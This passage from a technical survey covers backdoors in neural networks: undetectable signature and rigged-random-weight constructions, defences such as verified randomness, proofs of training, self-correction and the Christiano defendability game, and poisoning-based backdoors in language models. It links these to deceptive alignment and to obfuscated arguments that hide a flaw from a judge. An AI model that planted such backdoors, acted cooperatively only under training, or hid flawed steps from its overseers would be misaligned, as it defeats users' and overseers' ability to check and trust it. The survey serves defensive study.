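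A dishonest trainer chooses the pattern first and then draws random weights that the pattern nearly cancels. This slightly favours layers with many working patterns, since a layer with twice the average number is twice as likely to come up as in honest training. Most of the proof shows that this bias is small. When m is much smaller than n and the tolerance is not too tight, nearly all honest layers have close to the average number of working patterns.

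A client with unlimited computing power could search all 2ⁿ patterns and find the ones that work, but that wouldn't show that anyone planted one, because an honest layer would also contain some. An unlimited search would have exposed the tampering in the derivatives model and in the 2022 backdoors. Here the tampering consists almost entirely in the trainer knowing a pattern that works, and it leaves very little trace in the model.

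The key can still serve as evidence for people with ordinary computers. Nobody could feasibly have found it by examining the finished layer, so a whistleblower who produced it would have strong evidence that someone planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using the key to prove who trained a model. The trainer publishes the key, z, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output on z as on an input of all zeros.

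Publishing z also reveals the backdoor, as does releasing any input with its altered version. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer who needs to prove ownership more than once use zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that the trainer knows the key without revealing it.

Outsiders can't find a key of their own because efficient algorithms can't reach the very small totals that some patterns give. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, some patterns give totals about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than usual, but the best known efficient method gets down to only about 3% of the usual size, ignoring constants. If an outsider found two inputs with unusually close outputs, the difference between the inputs would be a list of whole numbers that the first layer maps close to zero, because the later layers can't have shrunk a large gap. Earlier work by Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others showed that finding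 such a list for a random layer is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems in the worst case.

### How much trace remains

Bogdanov and colleagues show how to find a small trace that the tampering leaves. Forcing each row to nearly cancel on the key slightly reduces its variation, so the squares of all the weights add up to about mn − m on average instead of mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). With a million inputs and m = 1,000, a client who uses this sum to guess whether the weights were tampered with is right about 50.4% of the time.

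The test works better on a smaller network. With n = 784 and m = 256, the size Bogdanov and colleagues used in their demonstration, the client would be right about 58% of the time. A regulator who combined the evidence from 25 such networks from one trainer, knowing that either all or none had a backdoor, would be right about 84% of the time.

The advantage doesn't shrink fast enough to meet cryptographers' usual standard. But the proof also limits the advantage to the same order, up to a logarithmic factor, so no other test can do much better on a single model.

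### The experiments

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. They chose embeddings because a classifier with ten outputs would have needed a narrowing layer. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot image and its altered version were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots.

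The theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula would give a strength of about 0.02, ignoring constants, even if the later layers preserved distances perfectly. The first layer would have to compress the image to fewer than 100 numbers for the strength to exceed 1. The later layers make this requirement stricter, because the activation function in the demonstration can shrink some distances by a factor of 100 in each layer. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, the formula gives about 2⁹⁸⁵ before accounting for distortion, so the theorem easily covers large images.

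Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a competing key for a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. The planted key gave totals of around 10⁻¹⁰ on their scale, while the best result from three other algorithms was between 0.03 and 0.13. The planted key was about 200 to 400 million times better.

But no honest layer of this size contains anything like that key. For m = 10, the best pattern in an honest layer would reach about 0.002, a strength of about 13 against the same algorithms. A client with unlimited computing power who found a pattern at 10⁻¹⁰ would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are statistically detectable. They think efficient tests would still miss them, but they haven't proved it.

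They ran a fourth algorithm, the lattice method LLL, only up to n = 50, and used the results to judge how strong a key could be before LLL would find it. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger layers. This is weak evidence, because lattice programs with higher-precision arithmetic routinely handle more than 100 dimensions.

### What the theorems cover

The table compares the 2022 theorems with later ones. All of them concern a dishonest trainer. "Weights" means that the client can read the whole model.

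| Backdoor | Models covered | Client's access | Assumption | Kind of undetectability | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, 2022 | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist | Computational | The same classifier without the signature check |
| Fourier features, 2022 | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights | Some lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Computational | The same training with genuinely random weights |
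| ReLU, 2022 | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Weights | Planted cliques are hard to detect | Computational | The same training with genuinely random weights |
| Obfuscation, 2024 | Any obfuscated network, and obfuscated language models if a steganographic function exists | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Computational | The original network after obfuscation |
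| Random first layer, 2026 | Deep networks that meet the three conditions above | Weights | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for strength | Statistical, up to an advantage of order √(m/n) | The same training with a genuinely random first layer |

Bogdanov and colleagues add that recent papers, including two from 2026, describe backdoors in more practical image classifiers, but these backdoors are either only computationally undetectable or have only experiments to support their undetectability.

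### Language models trained in the ordinary way

The signature argument still applies when a user can only send prompts to a language model. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of output the model gives, and a long prompt has room for a signature. Such a user can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

An ordinary language model isn't obfuscated, and training changes all its layers. None of these theorems shows that a trainer could plant a backdoor in such a model that someone reading the weights couldn't detect, or that a careful reading would find every backdoor.

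The part of the argument showing that tampering stays hidden does carry over. Training usually starts from random weights, and a trainer could tamper with those and then train honestly. As with the 2022 white-box backdoors, the finished model would be no easier to tell from an untampered one than the tampered starting weights were to tell from random ones. But nobody has shown that the tampering would still have any effect after training.

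The 2026 key works because its totals are almost exactly zero. With a million inputs, changing each weight at random by a thousandth of its usual size would raise a typical total from almost zero to about 1. Training doesn't change weights at random, but there is no evident reason it would preserve such a precise cancellation unless the trainer deliberately maintained it. A trainer who did that would no longer be following the honest method, so the proof wouldn't apply.

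Text causes a further problem because a language model looks up each word or word fragment in a table. A pixel's brightness can be raised or lowered by 1, but no fragment corresponds to an input altered that way. A version for ordinary language models would need a different kind of key and a proof that outsiders couldn't find one.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of the five theorems in the table depend on lattice problems, so new attacks on lattices could weaken them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography with computer-checked proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper presents a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG, which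 saw the results two weeks before release, concluded that they strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices in particular.

Before Anthropic's algorithm, the most practical attacks on structured lattices essentially ignored their algebraic structure, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). The algorithm exploits this structure when it is a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of very large degree n. If the number of structured components stays fixed, the running time is n^(O(log n)), the same form of growth as an exhaustive search for a planted clique.

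With n = 256, as in the current encryption standards, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but CIRG estimates that hidden constants bring the attack to far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the standards' smallest versions. The speed-up also applies as n grows, whereas the standards gain security by adding components while n stays at 256. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make it practical.

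None of the backdoor theorems is affected. The Fourier-feature backdoor and the strength of the 2026 backdoor rely on unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack. The signature and ReLU backdoors don't depend on lattices. The obfuscation theorem has a separate weakness. The best-supported constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation use bilinear maps from elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm.

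Extending the new algorithm to unstructured lattices would not contradict the assumption behind Theorem 7, which is only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove a version in which the first layer has a single output, but it requires the stronger assumption that lattice problems take nearly exponential time. The extended algorithm would refute that assumption for quantum computers.

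In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on structured lattices. A researcher developed the attack with the company's Mythos Preview model. It cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the method doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general.

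A paper by Daniel Simon could have been far more damaging, because it claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. By 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had refuted it, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). They proved that no correction to Simon's analysis could make the algorithm work, because the algorithm itself is flawed.

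The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also led to slightly faster attacks that run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a write-up generated largely by ChatGPT, derives one for structured lattices and extends it to some unstructured problems. The attack's running time is only just below exponential, which is too slow to contradict even the stronger assumption in the single-output version. It would start to help only at astronomically large input sizes.

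If an efficient algorithm for unstructured lattices appeared, the two lattice-based backdoors would fail in different ways. A client who had kept an old Fourier-feature model might be able to show that its trainer had tampered with it. The 2026 backdoor would stay hidden, because its undetectability doesn't depend on a computational assumption. But outsiders might be able to find colliding inputs as good as the trainer's, in which case the key would no longer give its holder any special power.

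## Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor, 2022 to 2026

A client who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still keep the trainer from planting one, or use the model in a way that stops a backdoor from working.

### Taking the random numbers away from the trainer

The white-box backdoors of 2022 and the deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues all depend on the trainer rigging the model's random weights. If someone else chooses those weights, the trainer cannot put the key in them.

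Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to arrange this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In the last case, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and add them up. The total is random if even one server is honest, because the others had to fix their strings before seeing the honest one. (A server that dislikes the total can still refuse to reveal its string, so the protocol needs a rule for that.)

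Checking the result takes little computation for these particular backdoors, because training never changes the random weights. If the client supplies a short seed and both sides use the same generator, the client can regenerate the weights and compare them with those in the finished model.

Some schemes need no outside source of randomness. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents one such scheme, ZKAudit, an audit system in which the trainer can hash the committed training data and use the result as random numbers. Retrying with slightly changed data, which Zuckerman worried about when sellers of derivatives hash the time, is nearly useless here. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and a first layer of ten outputs, only about one try in 2¹⁰⁰ would give honest weights that nearly cancel on a pattern the trainer had chosen beforehand.

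*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) requires the trainer to use a seed that nobody can predict before it appears. This rule is mainly meant to stop trainers from claiming a reward for a model they prepared earlier, but it would also stop them from preparing rigged weights in advance.

### Proofs of training

Even if the random weights are genuine, the trainer could still alter the finished network, as in the signature backdoor. A proof of training would rule this out too. The trainer commits to the data and the final weights, then proves cryptographically that running the agreed algorithm on those data with the agreed random numbers gives those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge version keeps the data and weights secret.

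Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports times for a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Proving one training step on 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) took about 17 seconds in the smaller of two settings and 31 seconds in the larger. A laptop verified the proof of one step in under 8 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds.

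At 17 seconds a step, one machine would need about 47 hours to prove 10,000 training steps, which cover 20 million tokens. A trillion tokens would take it about 260 years. Developers train large language models on more tokens than that, and they update every weight, which makes each step's proof roughly ten times as large. Many machines can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

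*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Its benchmarks use one synthetic sequence of 512 tokens and add up times measured separately for each type of operation, so they give a time estimate for a small piece of training and don't measure a full run. The same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users were sharing the machine.

Even a proof that was easy to produce would establish only that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. ZKAudit can stop a trainer from choosing the order of the training examples to produce hidden behaviour, but it doesn't prevent data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that the approach suits a client who knows exactly what to run and lacks only the computers. If the client also depends on the trainer's expertise, the trainer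 chooses the procedure, and a proof that the trainer followed it gives much less assurance.

### Adding noise to the input

A client who has the finished model can try to disrupt a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. One method in the 2022 paper runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. If the noise is somewhat larger than the change the key holder makes to the input, it should mask that change.

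The client therefore has to know roughly how large the change is. A trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor around it, for example by making the change larger or concentrating it in fewer coordinates. Adding enough noise to cover every possibility might make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness. A trainer who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that every noisy copy of that input gets the wrong answer too. The model's accuracy hardly changes, because these inputs are such a small share of all possible inputs.

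### Asking about other inputs

Their own method avoids the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. It builds on research from the 1980s into programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, whatever x and y are. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1%, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

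The same approach can defeat a backdoor if the correct answers at random inputs determine the correct answer at any other input, as they do for linear functions. Suppose an input is two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10, and the correct output is 2a + 3b + 1. A backdoored model is right almost everywhere but outputs 100 for every input very close to (4, 2), where the correct answer is 15.

To find the answer at (4, 2) without querying the model there, the client picks a random point, say (6, 5), where the model outputs 28. It then picks a second point on the line from (4, 2) through (6, 5), say (7, 6.5), where the model outputs 34.5. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line. The output rises by 6.5 from (6, 5) to (7, 6.5), which is half the distance from (4, 2) to (6, 5), so it must rise by 13 over that longer distance. The answer at (4, 2) is therefore 28 − 13 = 15.

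The model might be wrong on one of the two points. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs, this spoils at most 10% of pairs. A client who uses 25 pairs and takes the median gets a bad answer only if more than half the pairs are spoiled, a chance of about 1 in 6 million.

For this to work, each point must be uniformly random on its own. Otherwise the trainer could corrupt a region that the client queries too often. Choosing the second point uniformly along the line would break this requirement. Suppose the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball and the client wants the answer at its centre. Half of the points chosen this way would lie within half a radius of the centre, a region that contains only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the ball, so the trainer could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a rule for choosing the second point correctly in any bounded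 convex set.

The calculation magnifies small errors in the model's output. If the output had been 0.1 too high at the first point and 0.1 too low at the second, the client's answer would have been 15.5. Errors grow more with more coordinates, because most of the space is then far from any given input and the two random points tend to lie at similar distances from it. The theorem guarantees an error of at most δ at every input if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the model must be accurate to within δ/2,000 on most inputs for the guarantee to apply. However, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the client needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.

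Within that margin of error, the trainer can still bias the answer in any direction. A second version of the method removes this bias by comparing the model's outputs with some labelled examples, provided that the noise in those labels isn't malicious. It also reduces error growth to a factor of about n^0.9.

### Which tasks have the right structure

The method extends to polynomials. For degree d, the client queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the outputs. But errors can then grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where n is the number of variables. For a cubic in 100 variables, that factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the model would have to be almost perfectly accurate to begin with.

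Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a method for producing an entire clean model for functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd or even. The method requires every parity in the sum to have a weight of at least τ. The client first queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find all the parities with large weights. The trainer can't hide one of these or add a false one without making the model too inaccurate. The client then estimates the weights from its own labelled examples, without using the model, so the trainer has practically no influence on the result.

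The method covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input variables. The model must again be highly accurate, with errors on at most (τ/12)² of all inputs. That limit is 1 input in 2,304 for a decision tree three questions deep, and about 1 in 590,000 for one seven questions deep. The method is most valuable for functions that depend on about log n of the n input variables, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples alone.

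The client doesn't have to trust the model in any of these cases, because it can measure the model's accuracy on fresh labelled examples. But it must know that the task has the required structure and that the inputs are uniformly distributed. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for approving loans or recognising images, let alone for writing text. Even where they do hold, the defence only guarantees essentially the answer that an untampered model would have given, which may still be wrong.

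No version of this defence can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs reveal nothing about the one the client wants, and querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. The search for more tasks with the right structure is partly automated. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that discovers self-correction rules, including one for the sigmoid, a simple function used inside many neural networks. But a rule for one component doesn't provide a rule for the task the whole network performs.

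### Catching the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who examines each input as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but can differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
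4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and also knows the attacker's distribution well enough to draw inputs from it.

If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, defence could be impossible even in very simple classes, such as the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, and backdoor it by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0.

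For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but none of them can label 3 "yes" and 5 "no".

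Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Cdε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and C is a constant. The defender therefore wins reliably only if ε is well below 1/d. Otherwise the attacker can concentrate the distribution on d inputs that the class can label in every way. Changing the function's answer on one of them then affects only one input in d, and the new function looks as ordinary as the old one.

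When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning. It labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a function from those examples, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. The sample has to be small enough to have a good chance of missing all the altered inputs, but it may still include one, so the defender repeats the process many times and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, each with about an 82% chance of missing every altered input. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

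The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, but any efficient algorithm that can learn the class from random examples can replace it. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. This works because a backdoored function has to be an unusual member of its class, and relearning it produces a more typical one that agrees with it almost everywhere. The defender needs no labels of its own because the suspect function supplies them. But for a large neural network, relearning could take as much computation as training did.

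### Decision trees and circuits

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. Each input follows a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. A uniformly random input has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching a given leaf that is k tests deep.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and a leaf at depth k in the backdoored tree, and the two leaves give different answers. The trees then disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least one input in 2^(j + k). If the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, j + k must be at least 60, so one of the leaves must be at least 30 questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep. A defender who rejects every input that goes 30 or more questions deep will therefore almost always be right, and the check takes no longer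 than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer. Extending it to other functions may be hard. They give Thomas Read's example of a logical formula with a backdoor for a single input. At each gate, every combination of values is common among random inputs, so no single gate looks unusual when the formula evaluates the trigger.

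For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation do. In the proof, the original circuit is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere except on the trigger, and obfuscates a program that uses this key and has the wrong bit written in for the trigger. If the program had the right bit, it would behave exactly like the original, and the obfuscation would hide the difference between them. Since the right bit looks random even to someone who has the punctured key, nobody can tell that the program contains the wrong one.

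These circuits compute random-looking functions, so the theorem doesn't show that useful trained models are impossible to defend. A defender who had the original key could recognise the trigger immediately. Knowing how a model was built may therefore help even when inspecting the model itself doesn't. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits with few layers are defendable.

### How the game differs from the 2022 setting

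The 2022 theorems, the 2024 removal method and the game ask the client to do different things.

| | 2022 theorems | Removal without detection | Defendability game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's task | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one | Get an answer that the trainer hasn't influenced | Tell whether a given input is the trigger |
| Who chooses the input | The key holder, who can alter any input | The attacker | Chance |
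| What the client sees | Outputs only, or all the weights | Outputs only | The whole function and the input |
| What the client knows | The honest training algorithm | The structure of the task | The class that the function belongs to |

In the game, the defender has a suspicious input to examine, which the client in the 2022 setting lacks. The attacker's method must also work for a trigger chosen at random. The signature backdoor doesn't meet this requirement, because a random input almost never contains a valid signature, so the game's guarantees don't cover it. A client who reads the weights and recognises the signature check can still catch the triggers by running that check on every incoming input.

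Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is being trained. The game between attacker and defender fits deceptive alignment imperfectly, because nobody chooses a random trigger. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem, and have more hope for mechanistic defences.

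Other theoretical work suggests that a defender gains from computing after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task in which each input can have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the inputs can resist attackers who would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. The theorem covers inputs designed to fool honestly trained models, so it doesn't directly apply to backdoors.

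### Searching for backdoors in language models

Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data. They add examples in which every input that satisfies a secret rule gets a response they chose. The 2022 paper had suggested that such backdoors were unlikely to be undetectable, because existing statistical methods could find traces of the poisoned data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training on labelled examples installs a rule in a model, that training is itself a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. It also follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no attacker can install it by poisoning the labels.

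Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The simple rule activated the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule activated it if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Other experiments used three published attacks, whose rules depend on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. The table shows results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy weights triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%.

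| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models got 82–87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, and a method other than ordinary training might well find the weights. The experiment is therefore evidence only about what fine-tuning can install, and the broader claim depends on the proof.

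The defender in these tests received correctly labelled triggers, so the tests measure how well a defender can work out the rule after collecting examples, not how often one would notice a backdoor. Kaneko says triggers might come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident, and acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to find.

One experiment tested a more realistic search. The backdoor activated only if an input contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The defender generated candidate triggers with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for text likely to produce a given response. The defender then labelled each candidate by observing what the backdoored model did. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as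 many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew in advance which response the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

None of this contradicts the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because the trainers in those theorems write a signature check directly into the network or rig the random weights, rather than relying on labels. Proofs of training with verified randomness would block both methods but not poisoned data, which Kaneko's theorem addresses. A client who combined both defences would still have to find examples of the trigger, and might not be protected against an attacker who also tailors the training inputs to a secret key, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

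## What the results imply for checking long AI outputs

An AI can produce a codebase, research report or argument too long for anyone to read in full. The client has to take some of it on trust, as the buyer of a portfolio or a trained model does. The theorems about derivatives and backdoors don't directly cover such work, and how much they imply about it depends on its form and on what the person checking it can do.

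### How long the outputs are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

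The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

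Models do worse on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that, without help, its agents finish 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks delegated to them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

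Anyone who checks a long piece of AI work should therefore expect ordinary mistakes, whether or not anyone has planted a fault.

### What a sample can find

Suppose an AI delivers work in 10,000 steps, 20 of which contain separate faults, and each step takes a minute to check. Checking everything would take 167 hours. A reviewer who checks 300 random steps needs five hours and has about a 46% chance of finding at least one fault. Raising the chance to 95% would require checking about 1,390 steps, or 23 hours of work. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, the chance with 300 steps falls to 26%.

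A random sample works equally well wherever the faults are, so a dishonest producer can't avoid detection by placing them cleverly, but can make it less likely by using fewer. If a single fault is enough to ruin the work, a sample of 300 steps out of 10,000 will include it only 3% of the time. Detection also becomes less likely if the work grows and the number of faults doesn't. With 20 faults in 100,000 steps, a sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including at least one. If the number of faults grows in proportion to the work, the chance stays at about 45%.

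Some faults lie in how steps fit together. One function in a program might return a distance in feet while another expects metres, and each might match its own documentation. A reviewer who checks steps one at a time will never find this fault, even by checking all 10,000. If the reviewer samples 300 steps and also compares every pair, there is a 0.09% chance that the sample includes both functions.

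In a booby-trapped portfolio, even pairs reveal nothing. A long report can have a similar weakness. Suppose it estimates the cost of a project by adding up 10,000 items of about $100, each honestly uncertain by about $10. The random errors largely cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only $1,000. An author who adds $1 to every item raises the total by $10,000, and no single item looks wrong. (The same cancelling of random variation lets a few hundred lemons sink a pool of 10,000 loans.)

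Combining the checks can expose this kind of bias. If the reviewer prices the items independently, with the same uncertainty, and averages the differences, the bias will be about seven standard deviations from zero across all 10,000 items, but only 1.2 in a sample of 300. Similarly, counting the links in a graph can detect a planted group without locating it. To escape such a test, the author would have to raise some items and lower others in a pattern that the reviewer couldn't find.

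When a sample reveals nothing, an efficient test of the whole may still work, as it does on the graphs that Mao constructed.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The closest direct result about long outputs comes from experiments with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate, in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion in which even an honest expert who knew the conclusion was false couldn't identify the faulty step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

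A few flawed steps invalidate such an argument, but it has too many steps for spot checks to find the flaws. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long argument that is entirely correct. The two situations look almost identical to the judge, because every step checked in the correct argument will hold up, and so will almost every step checked in the flawed one.

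The honest debater might avoid the problem by persuading the judge that the opponent should be able to point to a flaw if there were one. The problem remains when the opponent couldn't find the flaw, or when the honest debater knows only from experience that the opponent could and can't explain why.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a test that doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally plausible. The honest debater is supposed to know that at least one claim is false without knowing which.

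As worded, the example doesn't quite work. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one on each side of its square root. The claim that there are no factors above X must therefore be false if X is below the square root, and the claim that there are none below X must be false if X is above it. The example works if both claims are about numbers up to the square root. For 39888977, a dishonest debater could claim that there is no prime factor below 4,000 and none between 4,000 and 6,315. Someone who knows only that the number isn't prime can't tell which claim is false. With RSA-2048, an honest debater who could always tell which claim is false would find the smaller factor after about 1,000 rounds of dividing the range.

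Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The judge would then have reason to trust the first argument more.

Their version in formal logic shows more clearly how one flaw can be hidden among many steps. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then uses new statements to split each assertion into two, so that a true assertion gives two true ones and a false assertion gives one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and any of them could be the single false one. A judge who checks 30 has about a 3% chance of finding it.

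This works only if nobody can find out whether the statements the debater picked are true. If someone could find out whether A is true, they would know which half of the argument contains the flaw, and they could find the flaw with ten such answers.

The experiments used physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short test of attention and critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters built their arguments from sub-claims that sounded relevant and were about 50% likely to be true if the answer was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments could be built for every physics question they had been studying.

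Long honest arguments were also hard to judge. In two examples, the honest argument had about 30 parts before half of it was written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

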